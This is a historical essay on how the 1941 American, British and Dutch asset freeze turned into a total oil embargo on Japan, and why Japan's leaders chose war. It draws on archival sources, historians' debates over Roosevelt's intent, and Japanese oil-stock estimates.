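# The 1941 oil embargo on Japan and when cutting off access provokes attack

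## What happened in 1941, and what is a preventive attack?

The oil embargo on Japan was a set of American, British and Dutch measures of July and August 1941 that cut off most of Japan's imported oil. The main measure was an asset freeze, which blocks a state's money held abroad so that the state cannot pay even for goods it may still legally buy. President Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the American order on 26 July, as Japanese troops were moving into the south of French Indochina (now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia). Britain froze Japanese assets the same day, and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) did so a day later. On 7 December Japanese aircraft bombed the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, and Japan began its conquest of Malaya, the Philippines and the East Indies. The embargo is probably the best-known case in which war followed a cutoff, meaning a supplier's decision to end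 another state's access to something that state depends on.

### What Japan wanted and what it had to import

Japan had been building an empire in East Asia since the 1890s. It took Taiwan from China in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910 and seized Manchuria, in China's north-east, in 1931. In 1936 the army gained the upper hand in Japanese politics, and its programme became government policy. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter of a US Army history, the programme's main aims were to secure a "firm position" on the continent, which in practice meant conquering China, and to expand into Southeast Asia for the bases and raw materials that would make Japan self-sufficient. The planners hoped to do this gradually and, if possible, without fighting. But a clash with Chinese troops in July 1937 grew into a full-scale war that the Japanese military had neither expected nor wanted.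 By 1941 Japan held most of China's coast, but the war had no end in sight.

Southeast Asia had resources that Japan lacked: oil and bauxite in the Dutch East Indies, tin and rubber in Malaya, and rice in Thailand and Indochina. According to *To Have and Have Not* (Marshall, 1995), Japan aimed to bring these lands into its own economic bloc and end Western dominance of Asia. The United States also feared losing access to the region. In 1940 it consumed 60% of the world's rubber and 40% of its tin, nearly all of it imported. Marshall quotes Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's chief Far East expert, who wrote that year that the country would have to fight any power that threatened to cut those trade lines.

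Scholars disagree about how the war in China was related to Japan's move south. Russett (1972), in *No Clear and Present Danger*, treats the southward move mainly as a means of sustaining the China campaign, and as a product of weakness more than strength. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, gives more weight to ambition and pride, and calls Japan a serial aggressor whose goals exceeded its means. The disagreement matters because a reliable offer of oil might have stopped Japan if it moved south out of fear of a shortage, but probably would not have if it wanted the empire anyway.

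Oil was the worst of the shortages. Record estimates that Japan imported 90% of its oil and that 75 to 80% of those imports came from the United States. The United States produced 63% of the world's petroleum in 1940. The Dutch East Indies produced only 3%, but no other convenient source could have met Japan's import needs.

Other figures differ somewhat. The maritime-security website CIMSEC puts the American share at 85%. A wartime newspaper item, *Japan's Oil Supply Is Vulnerable Item*, attributes two-thirds of Japan's total supply to the United States, a quarter to the Dutch East Indies and a tenth to Japan's own fields. Without domestic production, the American share rises to about 74% of imports, which is close to Record's lower figure. The Dutch share is less certain, since CIMSEC's figure leaves only 15% for all the other suppliers together.

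Japan had foreseen the danger of an embargo and was stockpiling oil. By CIMSEC's figures, it increased its oil imports from 30.6 million barrels in 1939 to 37.1 million in 1940 and stored the surplus. Most of the reserve meant to outlast an American embargo must have come from the United States.

### From moral embargo to asset freeze

American restrictions began as requests. In the summer of 1938, after Japanese air raids on Chinese cities, the head of the State Department's arms-control office, Green (1938), wrote to 148 aircraft manufacturers and exporters that the government strongly opposed selling aircraft to countries that bombed civilians. This "moral embargo" had no legal force, but the firms stopped the sales. At the end of 1939, Roosevelt (1939), in *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians*, extended the request to materials for building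 aircraft. The State Department also began to discourage sharing the know-how for making aviation fuel.

Until January 1940, a commercial treaty of 1911 prevented the United States from imposing an embargo aimed at Japan. Under its most-favoured-nation clause, the United States had promised to treat Japan's trade no worse than any other country's. The United States ended the treaty after giving the required six months' notice. The Export Control Act of July 1940 then allowed the president to prohibit or curtail exports of basic war materials in the interest of national defence. According to *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, part of the State Department's wartime history of its own policy, officials used the act to refuse export licences for aviation gasoline and most machine tools from August, and stopped exports of scrap iron and steel in October.

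After that the list grew. The State Department's document collection *Economic measures by the United States affecting trade with Japan* contains at least nineteen presidential orders and proclamations dated between 10 December 1940 and 28 May 1941. Copper went onto the list in January 1941, when the United States was supplying 80% of the copper Japan used.

The United States deliberately let ordinary oil keep flowing to Japan. On 24 July 1941, two days before the freeze, Roosevelt explained the policy to Japan's ambassador in Washington, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura. He said that if the United States had cut off the oil, Japan would have used this as a reason or pretext to move on the Dutch East Indies, and war would have followed. *Discussion With Japan 1941*, another chapter of the same State Department history, records the conversation. The government wrote this history during the war and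 had good reason to show that it had seen the danger coming. But in September 1940, almost fifteen months before Pearl Harbor, the ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, had already cabled that Japan would probably retaliate against an oil embargo, perhaps with a sudden attack by its army or navy.

By 1941 Japanese and American officials were each justifying their next move by the other side's last one. In March Nomura told Secretary of State Cordell Hull that he expected no further Japanese advances unless growing American embargoes compelled them. Hull answered that Japan had started the expansion and could end it. In July Nomura defended the occupation of southern Indochina as a way to protect Japan's supplies of rice and raw materials and to guard against encirclement. American officials saw the occupation as preparation for an attack further south, and Roosevelt responded with the freeze.

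*Executive Order 8832* (Roosevelt, 1941) was very short and only added China and Japan to the countries covered by an earlier freezing order. China was included at the request of its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, who wanted help controlling Chinese funds. The White House's *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets* (Roosevelt, 1941), issued the same day, explained that the order put all financial and trade transactions involving Japanese interests under government control. Neither text mentions oil. The officials in charge of licences and payments turned the freeze into a complete stop.

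The main dates, with those for 1941 taken mostly from a Japanese chronology, *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, are these:

- July 1937: full-scale war begins between Japan and China.
- 1 July 1938: the State Department writes to aircraft firms, starting the moral embargo.
- July 1939: the United States gives notice that it will end the 1911 commercial treaty.
- 2 July 1940: the Export Control Act becomes law.
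- September 1940: Japanese troops enter northern Indochina, and Japan joins Germany and Italy in an alliance, the Tripartite Pact.
- 16 October 1940: the American embargo on scrap iron and steel takes effect.
- 18 June 1941: Japan's economic talks with the Dutch East Indies break down.
- 2 July 1941: a conference before the Emperor approves the advance southward.
- 21 July 1941: France's Vichy government agrees to the "joint defence" of Indochina, which opens the south to Japanese forces.
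- 26 July 1941: the United States and Britain freeze Japanese assets; the Dutch East Indies follow on 27 July.
- 1 August 1941: the United States announces a ban on oil exports.
- 18 October 1941: General Hideki Tojo forms a cabinet after Prince Fumimaro Konoye resigns as prime minister.
- 26 November 1941: Hull presents American terms, and the Japanese carrier force sails for Hawaii.
- 1 December 1941: a conference before the Emperor decides on war.
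- 7 December 1941: Japan attacks Pearl Harbor.

Sources disagree about what the United States banned on 1 August 1941. *The US bans oil exports to all aggressor countries*, a note from JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical records, describes a ban on oil exports in general, while the Japanese chronology lists only aviation gasoline.

### A weaker state attacks a stronger one

Japan was a much smaller power than the United States. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) estimate that its economy was 15% the size of the American economy in 1929 and 23% in 1940. The American economy was by then still more than four times as large, and the gap was wider on measures closer to war production. According to Russett, Japan's own strategists estimated that American war potential was seven to eight times theirs, and Record describes a tenfold American advantage in industry.

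By 1940, Morton writes, Japan's navy was stronger than the combined American and British fleets in the Pacific, which helps explain why its commanders expected early victories. They did not expect to win a long war, and they knew they could not carry the fighting to the American mainland.

Japan's attack is puzzling not only because Japan was weaker but also because it was catching up, by eight percentage points in eleven years. Monteiro and Debs point out that in the standard models of war as failed bargaining, a rising state has every reason to keep the peace while its position improves. If either state strikes early, it should be the declining one. One possible explanation is that Japan's past growth was a poor guide to its future once its main supplier had cut it off. Trade-expectations theory starts from this idea and looks at what a state believes about its future access to vital goods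 and markets, rather than at how much it trades today.

Political scientists have names for the different kinds of attack and threat involved. A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes now because it expects its position to be worse later, although no enemy attack is imminent. Japan's attack fits the description well. After the freeze the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Osami Nagano, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, so every month of waiting used up part of Japan's ability to fight at all. (The idea had a supporter in Washington too: Record notes that Harold Ickes, Roosevelt's interior secretary, favoured a preventive war against Japan.)

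A *preemptive attack* is one that a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The United States was not about to strike Japan in December 1941. Roosevelt and his military chiefs regarded Germany as the greater danger and wanted no war in the Pacific. Japanese planners did feel sure that the United States would fight if Japan seized British or Dutch colonies, and they bombed the fleet at Pearl Harbor to weaken that response. But they feared a response to Japan's own attack, so the raid is better described as the opening move in a preventive war than as a preemptive attack.

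*Deterrence* is the use of a threat to keep a state from doing something it has not yet done. The United States tried to deter Japan from advancing into Southeast Asia by moving its fleet from southern California to Pearl Harbor and sending long-range bombers to the Philippines. *Compellence* is the use of a threat or penalty to make a state change or reverse what it is already doing. The freeze became compellence once American negotiators made withdrawal from Indochina and China one condition of renewed trade. Compellence is generally harder for the target to accept. A Japanese government could have held back from the Dutch East Indies without admitting anything, but leaving China meant giving up, in full view of its own army, what Japan had won in four years of war.

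A threat also needs *assurance*, a promise that a state which complies will not be punished anyway. Roosevelt offered this kind of assurance on 24 July. If Japan kept its forces out of Indochina, or withdrew them, he would seek a binding declaration from China, Britain and the Netherlands that the colony was neutral, with Japan free to buy food and raw materials there. Japanese troops kept moving in, and Nomura brought no reply until 6 August. By the autumn the United States was demanding more, and its assurance had become harder to believe. Record writes that Japanese leaders feared a retreat from China would lead to a demand for Manchuria as well.

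Such doubts reflect what theorists call a *commitment problem*, in which a peaceful bargain fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once its power or incentives change. Monteiro and Debs find this problem in the American position of 1941. Whatever the United States promised about oil, it would still control the oil afterwards and could stop the tankers again. Americans also had reasons to distrust Japan. In August 1939, Hull had complained to Nomura's predecessor that Japan repeatedly gave assurances and that its authorities broke them at once.

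Two days before he signed the freeze, Roosevelt believed that selling oil to Japan had kept war out of the South Pacific. Japan attacked nineteen weeks after he signed it. When does the threat of losing access restrain a state, and when does it push the state to attack?

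## How did an asset freeze become a total oil embargo?

The United States stopped selling oil to Japan in August 1941 without announcing it. The freezing order did not mention oil, and the following week's export rules still allowed Japan a quota. The oil stopped because a committee of three officials would not release Japan's frozen dollars to pay for it. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted this. The question matters for understanding cutoffs as threats, because a president who did not know he had cut off the oil could hardly have used the cutoff to bargain.

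### Why Washington moved from goods to money

Licensing oil product by product had worked badly. In July 1940 the United States restricted gasoline of 87 octane or higher, the grade that modern aircraft engines needed, but Japanese buyers found ways around the limit. According to the historian An Jae-ik's Korean-language article *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo* (2024), American officials noticed that Japan was importing aviation fuel mixed into ordinary gasoline and separating it at home. Purchases of ordinary gasoline also rose to about five times their 1939 average. A U.S. State Department memorandum reported that by April 1941 the department had licensed about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan since the restriction began. That was more than twice what Japan had normally imported from all countries in a year before the war. About 5 million barrels had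 not yet been shipped.

From 1937 American financial experts kept predicting that Japan would run out of foreign currency within six to eighteen months. They did not know that the Bank of Japan was building up a secret deposit of $160 million at the New York agency of the Yokohama Specie Bank, enough to buy American oil for three years. The agency broke the law by not reporting it. Bank examiners found the deposit in August 1940, which drew attention to Japan's money. Japan hurried to withdraw it in the first half of 1941. This account comes from Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007), which Vandenbroeck follows closely online.

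An embargo on American goods would have left Japan free to spend its dollars elsewhere, such as in Latin America or the Dutch East Indies, where sellers also wanted dollars. A freeze would have made those dollars useless everywhere. A surviving paragraph of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 already let the president block dollars owned by any foreign country, enemy or not. Officials drafted the freeze order in March 1941, four months before Roosevelt signed it.

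### One cargo, two licences

Before the freeze, a Japanese firm that wanted American oil needed an export licence and then paid from its own dollar account. After the freeze it also needed a Treasury licence to move the money, and the refusal of either licence was enough to stop the shipment.

Roosevelt's cabinet discussed how to use this power on 18 and 24 July. An Jae-ik reconstructs both meetings from the diaries of Harold Ickes and of the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau. On 18 July, Roosevelt opposed a complete embargo because he thought it would lead to war over the Dutch East Indies, as he would soon tell Nomura, but he accepted a cap on quantities and a stricter octane limit. On 24 July, he said he wanted a noose around Japan's neck but did not want to pull it tight yet. Daniel Bell of the Treasury noted that Roosevelt did not want to exempt oil from the freeze and wanted a policy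 officials could change from day to day without a new order. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, said an interdepartmental committee would make those daily decisions.

The job went to the Foreign Funds Control Committee. Its members were Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Treasury legal counsel Edward Foley, and Francis Shea of the Justice Department. On 29 July Acheson told the others that Welles thought it best to take no action on Japanese applications for the next week or so. The following day George Luthringer, a State Department economic official, sent Acheson a timetable. For two weeks the government would issue no licences and watch what Japan did. For the next two months it would allow some trade case by case, with Japan paying in silk for American oil, up to the average quantity of 1935–36. If relations improved after that, the two countries could sign an agreement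 on limited trade.

Welles proposed a policy on 31 July in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*. The committee was holding Japan's applications "without action" for the time being. Welles recommended refusing metals, machinery, rubber, wood pulp and most chemicals outright. He also proposed banning the better grades of oil, which could be made into aviation fuel, and limiting the rest to the normal amount of 1935–36. The committee would keep holding the oil applications until the export-control officials had implemented the policy, then grant licences under it. Roosevelt approved the letter with the note "SW OK. FDR".

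The next day, the State Department cancelled all licences for oil exports to Japan and to most other countries outside the Americas and the British Empire (Welles, 1941, *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs*). In the press release, which Welles passed on to Tokyo in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, licence holders were invited to reapply and promised prompt consideration.

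Officially, then, Japan could still buy oil. The U.S. Treasury Department's *The Treasury Department to the Department of State* (1941), dated 7 August, gives instructions to refuse payment for petroleum "except where an export license has been issued". On 11 August the State Department issued export licences for some oil to Japan and told the customs office in Los Angeles to release it, provided the Treasury licensed the payment. (An Jae-ik, citing Miller, writes that the department told customs that day not to load oil for Japan, but the editors' note to the published telegram describes a conditional permission.) The payment licences were never issued, and on 16 August Acheson reported to Welles that Japan had applied for $2.1 million worth of oil and held export licences for $180,000 of it, and that the committee was blocking even this by withholding the funds. According to Lehmann's *Keeping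 Friends Close and Enemies Closer* (2009), no oil left the United States or the Dutch East Indies for Japan after 5 August.

The freeze reached well beyond oil. The Treasury was holding up applications for 27,500 bales of cotton and $167,000 worth of minor goods such as fur waste and pencil slats, as well as requests to pay for Latin American goods from Japanese accounts in the United States. Welles had recommended ending imports of Japanese silk and purchases of Japanese gold, so Japan could not earn new dollars either. Raw silk had brought in two-thirds of its dollar income. Miller estimates that in late 1941 Japan owned more than $200 million in gold and dollars, enough for about four years of American oil at the earlier rate, but it could not use that money to buy any.

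### The July embargo and the 88% figure

Many accounts omit these steps and say that Roosevelt ordered a complete oil embargo in late July or on 1 August. The mistake goes back to the first week. On 4 August 1941, a New Zealand newspaper, the *Nelson Evening Mail*, ran the headline *No Oil for Japan* over a report that supplies of most oil products would continue at pre-war quantities. JACAR's note on the 1 August announcement makes the same mistake. *Eighty Years Ago* (Harmsen, 2021) says the freeze essentially halted trade on 25 July, which describes the result fairly well but doesn't explain how it came about. Even Lehmann, who describes the licensing procedure in detail, calls it "the July 1941 U.S. oil embargo".

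Popular histories also often claim that Japan lost 88% of its imported oil. The figure usually appears without a citation, and its origin is uncertain, though it may be one supplier's share from a pre-war year. An Jae-ik reports Miller's estimates that in 1938 Japan needed 7.31 million kilolitres of oil, imported 85% of it, and bought 5.53 million from the United States, which implies an American share of imports of about 89%. The Japanese scholar Satoshi Iwama puts that share at 71% for the same year, and Lehmann gives 82.1% for 1941. So 88% is near the top of the range for the American share alone, and it probably understates what Japan lost when the British and Dutch stopped selling too. Trade figures, which are a safer guide, show that Japan's oil imports fell from about 37 million barrels in 1940 to about 8.4 million in 1941.

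### What American officials expected Japan to do

Officials had studied the likely effects before they acted. In March and April 1941, naval intelligence and the Export Control Administration each wrote a report on Japan's oil. According to An Jae-ik, both agencies concluded that stopping only aviation gasoline would be pointless because Japan could refine its own, and that an embargo would hurt only if it covered all oil and the other producers joined. Japan would then have to live on its stocks, which the agencies expected to last two years of war, or seize the Dutch East Indies.

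The State Department's Far Eastern division came to much the same view. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, dated 31 July, explains why the department had let oil go to Japan for two years. It had expected Japan to respond to an embargo by pressuring or attacking British or Dutch possessions, not the United States, and thought that this could draw the United States into a war for which it was not ready. Bacon wrote that for the time being Japan was less likely to answer an embargo with a prompt move on the Indies, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June and Japan might face enemies on every side if it started a Pacific war.

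Acheson wanted a "bullet-proof" freeze and did not believe it would provoke war, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* (2013), an essay drawn from a book by David Roll. He argued that no rational Japanese could think an attack on the United States would end in anything but disaster for Japan.

Bacon's forecast was better than Acheson's. As she expected, Japan waited, and after four months it moved against the Indies. But she and most of her colleagues did not foresee that Japan would begin by attacking the United States itself. An Jae-ik suggests that Washington took comfort when no attack followed the freeze and when, on 8 August, Japan proposed a meeting between Roosevelt and Prime Minister Konoye, because pressure seemed to be producing talks. This is plausible, but An Jae-ik infers it from the timing and quotes no one who said it.

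### How Britain and the Dutch joined

An American embargo alone would have left Japan free to buy oil from the Dutch East Indies. Welles began discussing a joint response with the British ambassador on 10 July, and four days later Britain said it would impose economic sanctions. The British and Dutch governments were nervous because Britain was fighting Germany and the Netherlands was under German occupation, so neither could easily defend its Asian colonies. A British diplomat, Noel Hall, told the State Department that Britain would act on oil on the understanding that the United States would give considerable help if Japan moved south.

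The United States avoided giving the Dutch a security guarantee. When Acheson met representatives of the Dutch East Indies on 4 August, he told them that their government was completely free to decide what to ship. He also said that the United States had asked the American company Standard-Vacuum to stop shipping oil from the Indies to Japan, and that if the Dutch refused an export licence, the United States would refuse to release the payment. The Dutch replied that this was a political question as well as an economic one, and that they might want to discuss it first. An Jae-ik reads the reply as a request for a security guarantee. Roosevelt had come closest to giving one in a warning to Japan on 24 July. According to the record of his talk with Nomura, reproduced on ibiblio, he said that the Dutch would resist any seizure of their oil and that Britain would come to their aid at once. He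 then pointed to the American policy of assisting Britain.

The Dutch and British stopped supplying oil to Japan anyway, at first as a temporary measure. By mid-September the government of the Indies was asking whether the Americans meant to continue their embargo, and the State Department asked it to keep its own in place. On 22 September Britain reported that trade between its empire and Japan had practically ceased. On 26 and 27 September, about seven weeks into the embargo, the State Department first formally told both allies that it had used the freeze to stop oil to Japan. It asked them to do the same, and they agreed.

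### Did Roosevelt intend it?

The older explanations assume that Roosevelt did not intend a total embargo. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that the president's decision to keep some oil flowing got lost in the bureaucracy. A year later, Jonathan Utley agreed that Roosevelt had made that decision, but blamed Acheson for stopping the oil on his own authority. In Roll's similar account, Acheson ignored objections from colleagues while Roosevelt was meeting Churchill off Newfoundland and Hull was on holiday. When Roosevelt came back, he let the embargo stand, apparently for fear of looking like an appeaser.

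There was certainly confusion, with one office licensing exports that another would not let Japan pay for. But confusion alone would probably have let a tanker or two through, and every payment was stopped. Utley's explanation does not account for the first delay, because Acheson was following an instruction from Welles when the committee held back the applications, and Welles told Roosevelt so in writing two days later. If Acheson overstepped, he did so afterwards, by continuing to hold them back and dropping the quota that was supposed to follow.

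Miller thinks the freeze administrators acted much more deliberately. In his account, hard-line lawyers took over a measure meant to bring Japan "to its senses, not its knees" and used it to strangle the country. Acheson turned down every Japanese proposal for releasing funds, and on 22 November he boasted to Hull that the financial measures had done far more damage than the embargoes. This supports Miller's view of Acheson's aims, but it is weaker evidence of Roosevelt's. Miller himself thinks the president miscalculated, and he rejects the theory that Roosevelt set out to provoke an attack.

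Lehmann goes furthest, arguing that the United States made itself Japan's main oil supplier in the 1920s to gain influence over Japan and keep it from moving back towards Britain, and that the embargo was the planned use of that position. He thinks the obscure procedure was meant to hide the embargo so that Japan would react later, when it had less oil and the United States was better armed. He has good evidence that American leaders were trying to gain time. On 4 August Hull told Welles that he did not trust a word the Japanese said but wanted to seem to believe them, to delay their next move. A week later Churchill reported that Roosevelt would keep the sanctions in full force while negotiating, and hoped to gain a month.

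Still, a desire for delay does not show that a total embargo was planned in July. The quota that Roosevelt approved on 31 July was in an internal letter from one of his closest advisers. If the quota was only a cover for a total embargo, it is hard to see why it would have been presented as real in internal correspondence.

An Jae-ik's reassessment lies between these positions. He describes a policy that developed step by step over about two months, with tacit support from Roosevelt and Hull. His best evidence comes from after the freeze. On 2 August Hull said that only force would stop Japan, and that he supposed the Japanese had accepted a complete loss of oil as a deserved penalty for moving into Indochina. On 9 August Welles told a senior British official that the United States should keep talking to Japan but relax none of its sanctions. On 28 August Nomura complained to Roosevelt, with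 Hull present, that the oil had stopped. Roosevelt answered that Japan could have oil within its quota, but neither he nor Hull acted on the complaint.

The earlier part of An Jae-ik's account is less convincing. He supposes that Acheson was following Luthringer's timetable, but that timetable had trade resuming in mid-August, so something else must explain why trade did not resume.

On the whole, the documents suggest that in July Roosevelt wanted a restriction he could tighten or loosen and expected some oil to flow. By the end of August he knew that none was flowing and left things as they were. Lehmann lists other historians' explanations for his inaction, including fear of public opinion and a wish to protect the Soviet Union by turning Japan southward. By September the full embargo was Roosevelt's policy, even if he had not ordered it.

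### What Tokyo could observe

The Japanese government knew nothing of the debate in Washington. On 24 July it cabled its Washington embassy that the Americans might freeze Japanese funds or impose a general oil embargo, both of which it dreaded. American codebreakers read the cable, and ibiblio (1941) has the text. Japan got a freeze that worked as an embargo, along with public statements that oil was still for sale. Newspaper reports in the archive Papers Past quoted Washington officials calling the freeze the first of a series of economic moves, so Japan had reason to expect worse.

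The silence about how the freeze would be applied was partly deliberate. Luthringer had advised giving Japan no hint of the general policy during the first two weeks and making no announcement for two months after that. The White House had publicly announced the pre-war limit on ordinary oil, but Japan could not get even that much, so the limit did not show how much it could expect. The United States published no conditions for releasing the payments, and Japan received no partial shipments from which it might have guessed the rules.

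The U.S. Department of Defense's *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor*, which draws on decoded Japanese messages, records several attempts by Japanese officials and firms to get around the freeze. Officials in Tokyo suggested paying for Dutch oil in guilders, the Dutch currency, and the trading company Mitsui negotiated over this with two officials from the Indies. In late August Japan had to ask for permission to draw money to run its embassy and consulates. Mitsui also offered to swap $60 million of silk for American goods, mainly oil, which would have needed no frozen dollars. Acheson and Vice President Henry Wallace turned the offer down on 15 September. Japan was also learning that American oil was on its way to the Soviet Union, and a Japanese official asked Ambassador Grew to have the shipments recalled.

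Nomura and Hull were still discussing China and Indochina, but there was no published rule under which a Japanese concession on either would release any money. On 16 October, as Konoye's government fell, Tokyo received word that Hull advised postponing the question of how Japan would pay for petroleum. According to the message, the United States would decide what to do once the political situation in Japan was clear.

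## Why did Japan's leaders choose war over concession or waiting?

Japan's leaders moved towards war in steps between July and December 1941, and they kept talking to Washington almost to the end. They debated policy at Liaison Conferences, where the prime minister and senior ministers met the chiefs of the army and navy staffs. An Imperial Conference then ratified their decisions before the Emperor, who rarely spoke. After the war, former Japanese officers reconstructed these meetings for the US Army in a series of studies that includes *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* and *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*. The officers wrote largely from the navy's side and relied on Tojo's testimony at his war-crimes trial where no minutes survived, so their account of who wanted war deserves some caution. But the studies also reproduce policy texts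 and oil figures that the leaders had at the time.

### From the July advance to the October deadline

In June 1941, days after Japan's talks with the Dutch East Indies failed, Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Japan's old enemy in the north. Morton describes more than a week of argument in Tokyo over what to do next. The foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, wanted to attack the Soviet Union, the army wanted to go south, and Konoye wanted an agreement with the United States.

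The Imperial Conference of 2 July decided to advance south while continuing negotiations. The policy it adopted promised not to shrink from war with Britain and the United States. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* describes this as strong language for a limited step. The government wanted bases in southern Indochina to frighten the Dutch into selling oil. It risked losing its main oil supplier, the United States, to put pressure on a smaller one, and it seems to have put the chance that the United States would break off economic relations at fifty-fifty or less. The officers' studies call the embargo a complete surprise, which can't be quite right, since Roosevelt had hinted at one to Nomura two days before the freeze.

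The freeze divided the government. On 29 July General Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Cabinet Planning Board, which ran the war economy, urged an immediate final decision on war or peace. Morton reports that Admiral Nagano doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory before its oil ran out. Nagano advised the Emperor to drop the alliance with Germany and come to terms with the United States. The army thought that Japan had enough oil to fight and that leaving the alliance might not change American policy. Tojo, then war minister, agreed to Konoye's proposed meeting with Roosevelt only if Konoye used it to press for expansion southward. Roosevelt's government wanted the main disputes settled before any meeting.

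On 6 September an Imperial Conference decided that Japan would finish preparing for war by early October and meanwhile try to get what it wanted by diplomacy. If there was no prospect of success by then, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", in the words of *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, a translation in the records of the Tokyo war-crimes tribunal.

Japan's minimum demands made agreement unlikely. It wanted the United States and Britain to stop helping China, close the supply road through Burma, stop building up their forces in the Far East, and restore trade. In return, Japan offered not to use Indochina as a base for attacking any neighbour except China, to leave Indochina once there was a just peace in the Far East, and to respect the neutrality of the Philippines. It offered nothing that would have ended the war in China on terms the Chinese government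 could accept.

The high command then tightened the timetable. On 24 September, a day after the army began moving units, the two chiefs of staff told the government that it had to decide by 15 October. They wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March 1942, in case the Soviet Union attacked in the spring. That meant starting by mid-November, and the troops and ships needed about a month to get into position. From then on, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, the military timetable governed the diplomacy.

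### How long the oil would last

Japanese officials gave very different dates for when the oil would run out because they were counting different stocks. The shortest estimates are in the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), dated 29 July. The board excluded the stocks the armed forces already held. On that basis, Japan would need new supplies of light oil within about ten days, heavy oil within six weeks, ordinary gasoline within ten weeks and the best crude within four months.

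Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, told the September conference that the reserve of liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government limited civilian use. He probably excluded the forces' own stocks, because Nagano had told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for eighteen months.

Suzuki presented the fullest calculation, based on the Planning Board's figures, to a Liaison Conference on 30 October. Japan had 8.4 million tons of oil stored at home, about a year and a half of imports at the 1940 rate. The board assumed that war would begin in early December and that Japan would capture the southern oilfields within four or five months. It estimated how much new oil Japan would get in each year of war and how much would be left at the end. Subtracting the oil left from the starting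 stock plus new oil gives the consumption the board must have assumed. All figures below are in millions of tons.

| Year of war | Stock at start | New oil | Stock at end | Implied use | Implied use per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.70 | 0.56 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 0.70 | 4.75 | 0.40 |

With no new oil, the stock would have lasted about sixteen months at these rates, until roughly April 1943, which is close to Nagano's figure for the fleet. Suzuki told the conference that Japan's synthetic fuel plants could not make the necessary types in any quantity, so most of the growth in supply had to come from the captured fields. The plan therefore depended on taking the wells quickly, repairing them and getting tankers home.

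The assumed consumption looks low. Miller's estimate of Japan's needs in 1938, when it was fighting only China, works out to just over half a million tons a month. The board expected a war against three more enemies to use about the same amount in the first year and less after that. Deep cuts in civilian use might explain some of the low figure, but the forecast left little room for a long naval campaign.

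Under the plan, Japan would have only 150,000 tons of oil left by the end of the second year, enough for eleven days. The board also considered delaying the war until March 1942. The military and the civilian economy would then burn oil for another four months before the war began, and demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year of fighting.

This lets us estimate how much oil Japan would have used up by waiting. In the second year, planned use exceeded new oil by 2.4 million tons. If Japan ran dry halfway through that year, it must have started the year with about 1.2 million tons, which is 1.35 million less than under the December plan. Four months of delay therefore reduced the reserve by about 1.35 million tons, or a third of a million a month. At that rate, the whole reserve would have lasted about two years without a war, which agrees with Suzuki's warning that summer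 that Japan would collapse within two years because of the blockade.

But Japan would have lost its chance of taking the southern oil long before its own oil ran out. It needed almost all of the 8.4 million tons to last until the captured wells produced enough. By the board's figures, the spare 150,000 tons would have covered about two weeks of waiting.

No one could have forecast three years of war that precisely. The figures also left out oil that the navy had already moved to its forward bases, so Japan had somewhat more time than they suggest. Still, they show how a shrinking stock set a deadline for the choice. A country with a small but steady supply can postpone a decision and face much the same choice next year. Japan could still make peace later, but if it delayed war past a certain date, it could no longer expect to be able to fight. That date would come before the oil ran out,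 once too little was left for the war plan to work.

### Conceding, waiting or taking only the Dutch fields

As the first deadline approached, Konoye called four ministers to his house outside Tokyo on 12 October. According to JACAR, he and the foreign minister, Admiral Teijiro Toyoda, suggested solutions that included withdrawing troops from China, a step Tojo strongly opposed. Tojo admitted that accepting the American demands on troops would solve the problem.

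The navy minister, Admiral Koshiro Oikawa, could perhaps have stopped the drift to war by saying that the navy did not want to fight. Instead he said that Japan had to choose war or diplomacy and stick to its choice, and that the prime minister, Konoye, should decide. Konoye chose diplomacy and said he could take no responsibility for a war. Two days later Tojo proposed that the cabinet resign, partly because the navy still would not say whether it was for war. When Tojo became prime minister, the Emperor told him to reconsider the question without regard to the decision of 6 September.

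At Liaison Conferences between 23 and 30 October, the new cabinet asked how far Japan would have to reduce its demands to reach a compromise, and what would happen to its position in China if it fully accepted the American terms of 2 October. The surviving summary, *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* (1941), contains no answer to either question, although it covers most of the military questions at length.

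The army was the main obstacle to leaving China. Its prestige and political power had grown with the war there, as Russett explains, and its high command would not have tolerated a withdrawal. Tojo feared that extremists in the army would revolt, which was reasonable given the coup plots and assassinations of the 1930s. After Konoye's fall, he suggested an imperial prince as prime minister, because only a member of the royal family might be able to control the army and make peace.

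Civilian leaders also thought of China as something Japan already owned and could not give back. On 1 December Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Privy Council, which advised the Emperor, said further concessions would undo everything Japan had gained since its war with China in 1894. Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister by then, regarded the American terms as equivalent to national suicide. He was thinking of Japan's position as a great power, since the terms would not have ended the Japanese state.

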